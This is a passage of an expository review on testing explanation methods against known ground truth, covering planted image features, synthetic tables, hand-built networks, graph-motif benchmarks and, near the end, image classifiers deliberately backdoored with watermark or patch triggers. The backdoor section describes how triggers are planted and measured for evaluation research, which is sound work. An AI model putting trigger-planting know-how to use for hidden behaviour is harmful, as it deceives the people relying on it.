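Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks at r = 0.5, each to distinguish two similar bird species after one of five alterations: a watermark, blurring, dimming, a colour shift or pixel noise. Seventy of them exceeded 95% accuracy, and only those went on to the main test. The 30% that fell short is the closest thing to a measured failure rate in this line of work. Those 30 networks may still have used the planted feature, since any accuracy clearly above 50% at r = 0.5 requires some use of it, but they lacked the strong guarantee that accuracy above 95% provides. A benchmark without this screen would have scored methods on them too.

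On the 70 networks that passed, attribution methods should have assigned nearly all importance to the altered area. None of the five methods did so consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of importance inside areas that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues also tracked networks during training, when they relied more on the alteration as their accuracy rose. Only SHAP on watermarks showed a clear matching increase in the importance assigned to the altered area.

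They applied the same idea to 12,000 beer reviews. They assigned positive and negative labels at random, then replaced every article with "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. A network with attention, which gives each word a weight when combining them, reached over 97% accuracy. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention. This is consistent with the reference explanation because the network had already mixed information between neighbouring words before it computed the weights, so attention to a nearby noun could carry information about an article.

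In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review were tied to the label, while those in the other half varied independently of it. In the first training run on one such dataset, attention fell only on the informative articles. Zhou and colleagues then trained ten more networks, and the pattern did not persist, although accuracy stayed above 97% in every run. The first run alone would have made attention look like a better explanation than it was.

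They also tested rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the review using only those words. These models did nearly perfectly when all the articles were informative. When uninformative articles were present, the models tended to select some of those too, especially when trained by reinforcement learning. The selected words must contain a cue that the classifier can use, but the classifier need not use all of them.

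Zhou and colleagues recommend running such tests before explaining a model of real interest. A developer would train similar models that must use a known feature, then check that the planned explanation method finds it.

### What other benchmarks established about their models

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects into photographs of scenes. Their dataset, BAM, has ten kinds of object, ten kinds of scene and 1,000 images of each combination. Every image has an object label and a scene label, so the same images can train an object classifier or a scene classifier. Because each object appears equally often in each scene, a scene classifier that used only the objects would be right 10% of the time. This balance gives much the same protection as label reassignment.

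The protection disappears when BAM makes an object predict the scene, for example by putting a dog in every image of a bamboo forest and in no other scene. Yang and Kim, who designed BAM, expected a scene classifier to give such a dog high importance. Zhou and colleagues object that the classifier could rely on the scene alone, which still predicts the label perfectly. Yang and Kim did test the role of the other features, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the test images were unlike the training images, so a network might have failed on them only because they were unfamiliar.

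BAM partly avoids the problem by making comparisons. Its metrics compare either two inputs or two models given the same input, according to the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). Comparing two models requires only that one relies on the dog more than the other, which is a weaker assumption than a mask requires. That assumption still needs checking, because if both classifiers ignore the dog, it should have the same importance in each.

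*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) compares ten explanation methods using questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Some of its conclusions contradict earlier comparisons. The questions make it more likely that the network uses the relevant object, because that object changes with the question and a network that ignored it would often answer wrongly. But accurate answers don't show which other objects the network used. To find "the small sphere", it may have to compare that sphere with a larger one. Zhang and colleagues criticize CLEVR-XAI, among other synthetic datasets, for not guaranteeing that the network uses the intended features.

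In text, a shortcut can be a single word that gives away the label. Bastings and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, proposed a protocol for testing whether attribution methods reveal such words. They analysed four popular methods in many configurations and found that some configurations dismissed as inferior could outperform the recommended ones. This finding depends on the classifiers having learned the shortcuts, which is fairly easy to check in text because a designer can add the word to reviews of the opposite class and count how often the prediction changes.

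In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) aimed to produce models that "verifiably rely" on planted artefacts, then tested whether explanations would reveal an artefact to someone who did not already know about it. The explanations mostly failed, especially when the artefact was a blurred background. They also examined models that did not rely on the artefacts and found that attribution methods could wrongly indicate reliance. A benchmark that contains only models that use the planted feature can't detect this kind of false alarm.

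*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the milder conclusion that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown artefacts. It also compares models with and without the spurious correlation, so it needs evidence that the two groups differ. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues obtained such evidence directly in their 2026 cat-and-dog experiments by measuring how much accuracy fell when the watermark stopped predicting the class.

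### Synthetic tables have the same problem

The reference for a synthetic table usually comes from the formula that generated the labels. Akhavan Rahnama shows that this reference can fail to match the trained model even when the formula contains the right features. Each row of the Orange Skin dataset has ten random numbers, and the label depends on whether the sum of the squares of the first four is large. The reference marks the same four features as important in every row.

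In a row whose first number is 3 and whose next three are 0, the sum of squares is 9, well above the threshold of about 4. Setting the first number to zero reduces the sum to 0 and changes the likely label, but setting the second to zero changes nothing. A model that had learned the formula perfectly would therefore depend much more on the first number than on the second in this row. The reference describes the dataset reasonably well but describes this prediction poorly.

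OpenXAI, a benchmark for explanation methods, is meant to solve this by generating data in clusters, each with its own set of important features. Akhavan Rahnama plotted the decision regions of a neural network trained on a two-feature version with four clusters. In one cluster, the reference marked the horizontal feature as unimportant, but the network's nearest decision boundary used that feature to separate the cluster from its neighbours. The network had learned whatever boundary separated the labels, regardless of which features the designer had specified as important for each cluster.

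### Networks with weights set by hand

Some designers avoid the uncertainty of training by choosing the weights themselves. Zhang and colleagues built an image network that finds the most common foreground colour by counting pixels. It first has to recognise exact colour values, using only ordinary network operations. The function ReLU replaces a negative number with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. For whole numbers, Zhang and colleagues combine it as follows:

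above(i, x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

equals(N, x) = ReLU(above(N − 1, x) − above(N, x))

The first function returns 1 if x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise. The network detects the number 5 by subtracting "greater than 5" from "greater than 4". For x = 5 this gives 1 − 0 = 1, and for x = 6 it gives 1 − 1 = 0. A colour detector adds the results for the red, green and blue values, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU, so it returns 1 only when all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour. One version has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters.

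The designers know exactly what this network computes, but they still have to turn the computation into importance scores. Zhang and colleagues treat every pixel of a foreground colour as equally relevant. This is exact for each colour's count, but the network then applies a softmax function, which converts the counts into probabilities. Suppose the counts are 3 red, 2 blue and 1 green, which gives red a probability of 0.67. One more blue pixel would reduce this to 0.47, and one more green pixel would reduce it to 0.58. In an explanation of red's probability, the blue pixel therefore matters about twice as much as the green one, so an equal-weight mask is slightly wrong even though nobody trained the network.

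The network is still useful for finding large errors. Zhang and colleagues set a pass mark of 0.5 on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often confused positive with negative contributions. Integrated gradients, which compares an image with a baseline image, failed with a black baseline but passed with one that matched the very dark grey background. LIME passed or failed depending on how it divided the image into regions.

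Zhang and colleagues also built a version that responds erratically to unfamiliar colours, to imitate how trained networks treat unfamiliar inputs. They used it to examine the insertion test, which adds pixels in order of their supposed importance and measures how the output changes. The correlation between the test's ranking of attribution methods and the ranking from the known reference was 0.42 without the erratic responses and 0.02 with them. The same problem could affect any check for a planted feature that erases or adds pixels, including their own experiment with the split images.

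Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, built a network that detects small patterns and combines them with "and", "or" and "not". They did this instead of training a network partly because an object mask can't show which parts of the object matter most. An animal classifier, for example, may rely more on a face than on a tail.

The designers also had to decide what an explanation should contain here. If an image belongs to a class because exactly one of two patterns is present, they argue that the explanation should show both the pattern that is present and the place where the other is absent. If either of two patterns is enough to satisfy an "or", they split the credit between the two patterns. They excluded some images from the test because they could not settle on an unambiguous reference for them.

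Brandt and colleagues' scoring rule also favours some methods. For a pattern that supports the class, they trace its influence back through the network and multiply the first layer's weights by the pixel values. Gradient × input does much the same calculation, and it scored 0.90 on their overall measure of correctness. Integrated gradients scored highest, at 0.94. Brandt and colleagues note that it compares the image with a darker one, which suits the classes in their network that require a pattern to be present. With a black baseline, however, integrated gradients failed Zhang and colleagues' test. So even when the reference answer is based on known weights, the same method can score highest or fail depending on the network and the scoring rule.

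Both groups acknowledge that their models are less realistic than trained networks. The colour counter responds to exact values and the pattern detector uses tidy logical rules, whereas a trained network usually responds in degrees to many overlapping cues. Zhang and colleagues therefore give more weight to a failure than to a pass, as the designers of compiled transformers do.

### An ideal function beside a trained model

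A designer can also remove the network altogether. In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) introduced an attribution method that groups neighbouring pixels by colour and shape and estimates a Shapley value for each group. Their first experiment, E1, applied it to ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on 574 photographs, using an outline of the object in each photograph as the reference. They acknowledge that this reference may be wrong, because the network may recognise an object from a few details or from weak correlations.

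Their second experiment, E2, used the same photographs and outlines but replaced the network with the function

v(S) = |S ∩ G| / |G|

Here S is the set of visible pixels, G is the set of pixels in the object, and the bars mean the number of pixels in a set. If an object has 1,000 pixels and 250 of them are visible, the output is 0.25. Each object pixel has a Shapley value of 1/1,000 and every other pixel has a value of zero, so the outline is the correct explanation by definition.

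In E2, ShapBPT outperformed standard SHAP, which divides the image into rectangles, whenever both had the same computing budget. This is good evidence that ShapBPT recovers the shape of a region more efficiently. But it doesn't show whether ResNet50 uses whole objects, so it can't justify the outlines in E1. E2 also excludes methods such as Grad-CAM that need access to a neural network's internals. Rashid and colleagues call the ideal function less realistic than a deep learning model, which is fair, since no ordinary classifier gives equal weight to every pixel of a bird.

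They argue that errors in the E1 outlines should not bias the comparison because every method faces the same conditions. But the errors could still favour ShapBPT, which builds its regions to follow visible borders and so tends to highlight whole objects. Suppose ResNet50 recognises a bird from its head, which covers 30% of the outline. A perfect map of the head would score 0.3 on the overlap measure, while a map of the whole bird would score 1. ShapBPT's advantage was less clear on the E1 measures that do not use the outlines. It did better when the test removed important pixels, but standard SHAP did slightly better when the test added them.

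### References measured on the trained model

The most direct solution is to let the designer plant the parts of the input and then measure how much the trained model uses each one. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* does this by removing one part at a time:

importance of part j = f(x) − f(x without part j)

where f is the model's output for the class. The approach comes from FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published in 2023. A bird's class depends on its combination of parts, such as its beak, wings and tail. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the network has learned from similar images before the designer removes anything. This greatly reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

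The 2026 framework extends the idea to silhouettes of the birds, time series that trace their outlines, and tables. It does not require an accurate model, because each reference comes from the model's own output. The time-series classifier had an F1 score of only 0.63, which is far too low for an argument like that of Zhou and colleagues but acceptable here, because incorrect predictions can be explained as well as correct ones.

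No method did well on every kind of data. On a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.38 for silhouettes and 0.52 for time series. For tables, the plain gradient scored 0.98, compared with 0.64 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for LIME.

The definition of the reference probably explains much of that last result. The table experiment reduces a feature by one step out of 100, rather than removing it, and measures the change in the output, which is very nearly how one would calculate a gradient. Integrated gradients instead measures the effect of moving every feature from zero to its current value. The reference correctly describes the model's response to a very small change, but not to a larger one.

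Removing one part at a time also fails when the input contains redundant evidence. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 if the image shows the wings, the tail or both, and 0.05 if it shows neither. When both are present, removing only one doesn't change the probability, so the reference gives each an importance of zero. A Shapley method would give each 0.45 and lose points, although it describes the network better. A designer could avoid this by also removing parts in combination, but this requires many more tests.

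Unlike the hand-set networks and the ideal function, this framework uses a trained model, but it doesn't use natural data. Its inputs must be made of parts that someone can remove cleanly. An ordinary photograph doesn't come with a list of parts, and removing an object from it means inventing whatever was behind. The framework also assigns the same importance to every pixel in a part, even if the network uses only the tip of the beak.

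## Why can a graph benchmark mark a correct explanation wrong?

A graph is a set of nodes, such as people or atoms, joined by edges, such as friendships or chemical bonds. A graph neural network predicts something about a node, or about the whole graph, by passing information along the edges. In each layer, every node combines its own value with those of its neighbours, so after three layers its value can depend on anything within three steps of it. Explanations of a prediction usually pick out the edges or nodes that mattered to it.

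The standard test dates from 2019, when Rex Ying and colleagues introduced GNNExplainer, a method that searches for a small part of the graph from which the network still makes the same prediction. They tested it by planting motifs, which are small fixed patterns, in random graphs. To build their BA-Shapes dataset, they attached 80 "houses" to a random graph of 300 nodes and then added some random edges. Each house is a square with a triangle on top and has five nodes and six edges. The network has to classify each node as the top, a shoulder or a bottom corner of a house, or as not part of a house. The reference explanation for a node in a house is the whole house.

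*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) states the assumption behind such datasets: "GNN models must capture such patterns for a successful training". Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer had already disputed it in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises the pitfalls they identified.

### How a network can succeed without the motif

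A network can predict one class by default. Suppose every graph contains either motif A or motif B. The network's score starts at −2, a constant called the bias term, and rises by 5 if the network detects B. The network predicts B if the score is positive and A if it is negative. A graph with motif A scores −2, and would still score −2 without the motif. The network doesn't use A, so a benchmark that treats A as the correct explanation marks a faithful explanation wrong.

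Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, found signs of this, which they call "laziness". In their Grid-House dataset, negative graphs contain either a house or a 3 × 3 grid, and positive graphs contain both. They measured how well each explanation matched the planted motifs and how well it accounted for the network's output. For positive graphs, the two scores rose together across combinations of network and explanation method. For negative graphs, a high score on one mostly came with a low score on the other. We would expect this if the networks detected the pair of motifs and classified a graph as negative when the pair was absent.

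Motifs also contain redundant evidence. Ignoring edges to the rest of the graph, the top of a house has two neighbours with three edges each, while a bottom corner has one neighbour with three edges and one with two. A network can tell these positions apart by adding up the neighbours' edge counts, which gives 6 for the top and 5 for a bottom corner. The sum for the top does not involve the bottom edge of the house, so a faithful explanation would then leave that edge out and find only five of the six edges in the reference. The gap can be much larger. Longa and colleagues point out that a single square, which has four of the twelve edges in their 3 × 3 grid, is enough to identify the grid because the random part of the graph contains no squares.

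Sometimes the reference is correct but too easy to guess. A shoulder's neighbours in the house are the top, the other shoulder and a bottom corner, so a method that ignores the network and names the shoulder and its neighbours finds four of the house's five nodes. According to Chaszczewicz, *GraphFramEx* (2022) showed that simple baselines almost always beat purpose-built explanation methods on the original synthetic datasets. One of these baselines was PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often a random walk along the edges would visit them. A high score on these datasets is therefore little evidence that a method has learned anything about the network.

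A weakly trained network causes a different error. It might learn only that nodes with very many edges lie outside houses, and guess the rest. If an explanation method then fails to highlight a house, the network is the cause. To guard against this, Longa and colleagues required a training accuracy of at least 95% and discarded seven of their 42 combinations of dataset and network type.

Finally, the architecture may force a network to use nodes outside the motif. Many graph networks average over a node's neighbours. Suppose two neighbours in the motif each send the value 1 and one neighbour outside it sends 0. The average is 2/3, but without the outside edge it would be 1. That edge affects the result, so a faithful method should give it some credit, but the reference gives it none.

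The Stars dataset of Longa and colleagues shows how hard it is to foresee such effects. Each graph is a random graph with one, two, or three to four star-shaped motifs attached, and the network has to classify it by the number of stars. When Longa and colleagues gave the trained networks only the stars, every network classified every input as "three or four", even a single star. The networks must therefore rely on something besides the stars. What they do use is less clear, because they were trained only on graphs with a random part and may have behaved differently without it.

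### How much of the house does the network need?

Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, examined the house itself. They trained a three-layer network on BA-Shapes, showed it only part of the graph around a node, and measured the entropy of its prediction:

H = −(sum over classes c of p_c log p_c)

where p_c is the probability the network gives to class c. Entropy is zero when the network is certain of one class and highest when it considers all four equally likely. The table gives the averages. The receptive field is everything within reach of the network's three layers.

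| Part shown to the network | Top | Shoulder | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house (the reference) | 1.21 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| The whole receptive field | 1.31 | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| The node alone | 1.25 | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The house is clearly the best of the three only for the bottom corners. For the top, the network is barely more confident with the house than with the node alone, and for the shoulders, the whole receptive field does slightly better than the house.

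Himmelhuber and colleagues then tried smaller parts of the house on left shoulders. The square and the triangle each led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, with entropy about as low as for the whole house. They argue that the simplest sufficient explanation is best, so either shape would be a better reference than the house. If the square is enough to identify a left shoulder, the two roof edges add nothing. But the usual reference is the whole house, so a method that returns the square finds only four of the six edges, and one that returns the triangle finds three.

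This experiment shows that the house contains redundant evidence, but not which part the network uses when it sees all of it. A network that can manage with either shape may combine them, in which case the whole house is the right reference after all. Replacing the house with the square would also create a new error if the benchmark then marked the triangle wrong. (Circuits inside a network raise the same problem of several valid answers.)

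As a remedy, they propose a motif search, in which the designer computes the entropy and accuracy for several candidate motifs around the node and uses the best one as the reference. The designer has to repeat the search for each new network and can only choose among the motifs that came to mind.

GNNExplainer gives every edge a score, and researchers usually keep the top six because they know a house has six edges. Himmelhuber and colleagues found that, for nodes at the tops of houses, the network changed its prediction in 66% of cases when given only the top six edges. Across all of BA-Shapes, this happened for 19% of GNNExplainer's explanations and 39% of those from a related method, CF-GNNExplainer. The common AUC score hid much of this because most edges near a node are outside the house and easy to rank low. For nodes at the shoulders, GNNExplainer had an AUC of 0.98, but its top six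 edges included only 51% of the house's edges on average.

Some evidence also supports the old motifs. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) scored explanation methods in two ways on BA-Shapes, on a similar dataset of six-node rings attached to a tree, and on a set of molecules. One score measured how well the explanation agreed with the reference, and the other measured whether the explanation was necessary and sufficient for the network's prediction. The two scores were strongly correlated, so methods that find the planted motif tend to find something the network depends on. That would be surprising if the networks ignored the motifs. But the correlation could be just as strong if the networks used only part of each house, such as the square, since a method that finds the whole house also finds the square.

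### Faber and colleagues' replacement datasets

Faber and colleagues still preferred synthetic data to the usual deletion tests on real graphs, because those tests produce unfamiliar inputs and miss any motif that has a substitute elsewhere in the graph. They therefore designed three new datasets, called infection, community and saturation in their code.

In the infection benchmark, some nodes of a random graph with one-way edges carry a disease, and the network has to predict how many steps each node is from the nearest infected one. The reference explanation is the shortest path between the two nodes. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) used a version with 50 infected nodes out of 1,000, on which a four-layer network reached perfect test accuracy.

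This design avoids most of the pitfalls. The benchmark scores only nodes with a single shortest path, so cutting any edge on that path changes the correct answer. The altered graph is still an ordinary random graph, so a network that is accurate on such graphs has to change its answer too. The benchmark leaves out the class of nodes that are too far from any infection, because there is nothing for the network to find and that class is the natural default. Naming the nearest neighbours is also a poor strategy, because most of them are not on the path.

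However, this excludes most nodes. In a 5,000-node version, *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) could score only 1,057 nodes for a two-layer network and 974 for a three-layer one. Longa and colleagues instead accept any valid path and count the best match. This keeps more nodes but may penalise a method for correctly reporting that the network used two paths.

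The network must also check nodes off the path, because "three steps" is correct only if no infected node is closer. If a direct neighbour became infected, the answer would change to one step, so an explanation that gives some credit to healthy neighbours is not wrong. Longa and colleagues recognise this for the distant nodes, where their reference includes every path along which an infection could have arrived.

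Results from He and colleagues suggest that the omission matters little for finding the main path. They searched the trained network for the path that contributed most to each prediction. An exact search recovered the reference path in 99.07% of cases, while an approximation that took about as long recovered it in 91.12%. If the network had used other routes, the exact search should not have matched the reference so often, so the approximation's extra errors look like real errors of the method.

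The community dataset concerns groups of nodes that have many edges among themselves and few to the rest of the graph. Redundancy is a greater risk in this kind of task because a node in a dense group usually has several neighbours that indicate the same answer.

The saturation dataset tests negative evidence, meaning parts of the input that count against the prediction. In He and colleagues' version, each graph has 10 red nodes, 10 blue nodes and 1,980 grey ones, and the network predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. The network has one layer and no bias term, and it adds up a contribution from each neighbour. If red contributes 1, blue −1 and grey 0, a node with three red neighbours, one blue and twenty grey scores 2. The red edges support the answer "red", the blue edge opposes it, and the grey edges are irrelevant. Without a bias term, the network has no default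 class, and every coloured neighbour changes the total, so none is redundant.

Faber et al. found that no method mastered all three datasets. The gradient-based methods had mixed results, while GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer, both designed for graphs, did poorly. He et al. explain one of these failures. GNNExplainer adjusts a weight between 0 and 1 for each edge. Because the weight can't be negative, blue and grey edges both end up at zero. Running GNNExplainer again for the opposite class and subtracting the results restored the missing information. The difference had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to the network's gradients, which matched the reference.

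He and his colleagues also tried a version with three colours, where the reference for two colours no longer fits. Blue has to count against red in the two-colour task because the network produces a single score. The three-colour network produces a separate score for each colour, and it learned to recognise red without counting the other colours against it. A designer who kept the two-colour rule that other colours are negative evidence would have marked a correct explanation wrong, even though the task had hardly changed.

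### Does ShapeGGen guarantee that a model uses the motif?

In *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) respond to these criticisms with a generator called ShapeGGen. They acknowledge that a network may rely on "an entirely different rationale" from the reference, and say their datasets avoid redundant explanations, weak predictors and trivially correct answers.

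ShapeGGen builds many small subgraphs, each around its own motif, and then connects them. The main dataset uses 1,200 houses in subgraphs of about 11 nodes each. The generator adds connecting edges in such a way that every node has either one or two houses in its immediate neighbourhood. The label is

f(v) = (number of houses with at least one node next to v) − 1

so it is 0 for one house and 1 for two. The reference marks all the house nodes within three steps of v, because the network has three layers. If a node has more than one valid explanation, the benchmark counts the best match.

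Trivial answers seem to score badly. On a measure of overlap where 1 is perfect, randomly chosen nodes scored 0.148 and the best method, SubgraphX, scored 0.324. GNNExplainer scored 0.102, below random. SubgraphX works by testing subgraphs on the network, so its higher score suggests that the networks used the houses to some extent. But Chaszczewicz notes that gradient-based methods scored best when Agarwal and colleagues tested three datasets of real molecules.

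The construction does not guarantee that the network uses the houses, mainly because each node also has a list of features. In the main dataset, four of the 11 features are "informative", meaning that the generator computes the node's label first and then draws these features from a distribution that depends on it. A network can therefore predict the label to some extent without using the edges. Agarwal and colleagues provide a setting that controls how easy the task is for a classifier trained only on the features. If there were one cluster of nodes per class, with equal class sizes and centres two standard deviations apart, such a classifier would be right 84% of the time.

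Informative features reintroduce redundant evidence. ShapeGGen has one reference that marks the houses and another that marks the informative features. If a network relied mostly on the features, the reference that marks the houses would be wrong. A simple fix could be to make all the features random. Otherwise, the designer could find the best accuracy possible from the features alone and require the network to clearly exceed it, as Zhou and colleagues did for watermarks.

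Even a network that used only the edges might not need to recognise houses. Every node has at least one house nearby, so the task is to detect a second, which is nearby only if a connecting edge leads to it. The generator is more likely to place connecting edges between nodes that already have many edges, so a network could get some of the answers right by counting a node's neighbours.

The reference also includes more than the label depends on. Suppose a node is next to one house and another house begins two steps away. The node's label is 0 because the second house is not in its immediate neighbourhood, but the reference marks both houses as equally important. A method that highlighted only the adjacent house would lose about half its recall, although it had found the only house that counts towards the label.

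### Benchmarks that avoid a planted motif or test it

*GraphFramEx* largely does without reference explanations. It criticises the field's reliance on "few inadequate synthetic datasets" and compares methods on ten real ones, measuring how the network's output changes when the explanation is removed from the graph or when only the explanation is kept. Chaszczewicz reports that plain gradients did best overall. *GraphFramEx* also includes a decision tree that recommends a method for each purpose, but in a test on a new dataset, the best method was one that the tree never recommended. A mistaken motif can't affect this approach, because nobody has to guess what the network learned, but Faber and colleagues' objections to deletion still apply.

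*BAGEL* (2022) likewise warns that it is not always clear whether a model used the supposed ground truth, and it adds measures that don't need one, such as how small an explanation is and how stable it remains when the input changes slightly. *GInX-Eval* (2023) keeps the planted explanation but puts it through the same test as the explanation methods, a random explanation and an inverted one that gives the motif the lowest scores. If the planted motif did no better than a random choice of edges, a designer would have good reason to doubt it, provided the test was sound.

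Newer work still uses infection but makes its spread more realistic. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) simulates a disease spreading through a network of contacts, starting with 2% of people infected. The graph neural network predicts who will be infected after a set number of steps, and the reference is the chain of infections recorded in the simulation. When a person could have caught the disease by two routes, the record contains only the route the disease took, but the graph neural network may have had equally good evidence for the other.

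*Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) largely solves this by running the simulation 1,000 times and including in the reference every chain with a probability above 5%. Each contact between a sick and a healthy person transmits the disease with probability 0.1 if both wear masks and 0.9 otherwise. A chain of two unmasked contacts has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so if two such chains lead to the same person, the reference includes both, whichever one caused the infection in a particular run.

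The repeated simulations also show how accurate a network can be. Transmission is partly random, so even a perfect predictor would be right only about 84% of the time. A designer who didn't know this limit might dismiss a good network as badly trained. However, a score close to 84% would not prove that the network follows chains of infection. People with many recent unmasked contacts are more likely to be infected, so a network might score well just by counting those contacts. To rule that out, the designer would also need to know how accurate contact counting alone could be.

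## Does a model with an injected backdoor respond only to the intended trigger?

A backdoor looks like ideal ground truth because the designer chooses the trigger and can measure its effect on the model. The designer runs the network on a photograph with and without the trigger and compares the outputs. The two images differ only in the trigger, so the trigger must have caused any change in the output.

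Backdoored models often respond very strongly to the intended trigger. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called BackX from image classifiers that give one target label to any image with a certain watermark. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one of these networks gave the target label to practically every watermarked image, while a network without the backdoor did so for 0.8%. The backdoored network was still 92.8% accurate on clean images. Even if it had given the target label every time it misclassified a clean image, the watermark must have changed at least 92% of its answers. The strictest version of Zhou and colleagues' label reassignment guaranteed a change in only 45% of answers for a network with 95% accuracy.

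This shows that the trigger is sufficient to set off the behaviour, at least on images like those tested, but not that the network uses the whole trigger or that nothing else sets off the behaviour.

### What the success rate leaves open

Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, illustrate their benchmark with a network that labels any photograph "tench", a kind of fish, when a yellow square appears at the bottom right. Suppose the square is 20 pixels wide and always in the same place, slightly away from the border. At least three different networks would pass the designer's test:

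| Test image | Network that detects yellow | Network that detects a square outline | Network that detects any foreign patch in that place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square, usual place | tench | tench | tench |
| Yellow disc, usual place | tench | correct label | tench |
| Blue square, usual place | correct label | tench | tench |
| Yellow square, elsewhere | tench | tench | correct label |

The success rate covers only the first row. Accuracy on clean images barely tests the other rows, because few ordinary photographs have a yellow disc or a blue square in that spot.

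The reference explanation is the full square of 400 pixels. If the network detects the outline, only the 76 pixels along the square's border matter, so a faithful map would have a recall of 19%. Because an edge is a contrast between two sides, the map might also include the 84 pixels just outside the border, which would reduce its precision to just under one half. If the network detects any foreign patch, the reference gives the right location but the wrong feature, and a map can't show that the feature is wrong. If the network detects yellow, the square could contain redundant evidence. For example, if 100 yellow pixels are enough, restoring any one quarter of the square doesn't change the output, although the network may be using all four.

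Designers can rule out some unintended cues by varying the trigger. If a square trigger appears in different positions, the network can't rely on position. Giving each of eight colours its own target label forces the network to use colour, at least to choose between the labels. Lin and colleagues did both in some of their models, and their results suggest that some cues are much harder to learn than others. With the triggers in the corner, their AlexNet network gave the right target label 96% of the time when the eight triggers differed in colour, but 36% of the time when they differed in shape. Someone who plants a yellow square in such a network therefore has little reason to assume that the network responds to its shape.

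### Attribution maps scored against the trigger

Lin and colleagues tested seven attribution methods on 36 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Half the networks had one square trigger in one of three sizes, and half had eight triggers with different target labels. They measured each network's accuracy on clean images and how often a trigger produced its target label. The rate was 82% to 100% for the single triggers, but as low as 36% for the sets of eight. They then ran the attribution methods only on images where a trigger had produced its target label, so failures of the backdoor didn't affect the scores.

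They drew a box around the area that a method highlighted and measured the box's overlap with the square trigger. This happens to work for a network that detects the trigger's outline, because a box around the outline covers the whole square. But a perfect map would score only 0.25 if the network used one quarter of the square.

Their second measure replaced the highlighted area with the original pixels and recorded how often the correct label returned. In one example from AlexNet, a method highlighted almost the entire trigger, but the few trigger pixels that remained still produced the target label. Lin and colleagues treat this as a limitation of using attribution methods to clean up images. It is also evidence that the network did not need the whole trigger in that image. In VGG16, another network, one method highlighted only the edges of large triggers, and restoring those edges often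 failed to bring back the correct label. The method may have been wrong, or the edges and the interior may each have been enough to produce the target label, and the restoration test can't distinguish between these explanations.

The same measure gives high scores to maps that highlight too much. For a small corner trigger in a third network, ResNet50, Grad-CAM's map had an overlap of only 0.16, but restoring its box brought back the correct label every time because it contained the whole trigger along with much else.

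Yang and colleagues object that Lin and colleagues' benchmark cannot guarantee that the trigger alone changes the prediction. They argue that BackX can, because its triggers succeed almost every time and its watermark overlaps many different photographs during training. The objection seems too strong. In both benchmarks, the stamped and clean images differ only in the trigger, so any change in the prediction must be due to it, perhaps in combination with the rest of the image. Neither benchmark's checks establish that every part of the trigger contributes.

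Whether this matters depends on the measure. One BackX score, trigger recall, is the share of the watermark's pixels that a method ranks among the most important, so it assumes that they all count. Another score replaces the top-ranked pixels with clean ones and asks whether the network still gives the target label. If the network uses only a third of the watermark, a map of that third would do badly on the first score and well on the second. A finer version of the second score uses the network's raw output f for the target label:

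remaining effect = (f(restored) − f(clean)) / (f(stamped) − f(clean))

If the output is 2 for the clean image, 12 for the stamped one and 4 after restoration, one fifth of the trigger's effect remains. Yang and colleagues combine this fraction with recovery of the correct label, so that a method can't score well just by finding pixels that disturb the target label.

They were surprised that making the watermark more visible did not make it easier for attribution methods to locate. They attribute this to a network being able to learn a clear trigger without much fine adjustment of its weights. Alternatively, a network may need only a small part of a conspicuous watermark. Faithful maps would then cover less of it, and trigger recall would fall even though the methods were no worse. Covering parts of the watermark and measuring the success rate again would help distinguish between these explanations.

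Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, took more precautions against such shortcuts. Their triggers included small pictures, such as a clownfish, which they placed at random positions with varied colours. They blurred the borders so that the network could not simply associate sharp edges with the trigger. They then compared 16 attribution methods with an edge detector that does not use the network. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in output, consistently did better than the edge detector. The precautions make it more plausible to treat the whole clownfish as the ground truth, but the network might still recognise it from one or two stripes.

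### Neural Cleanse and triggers that nobody planted

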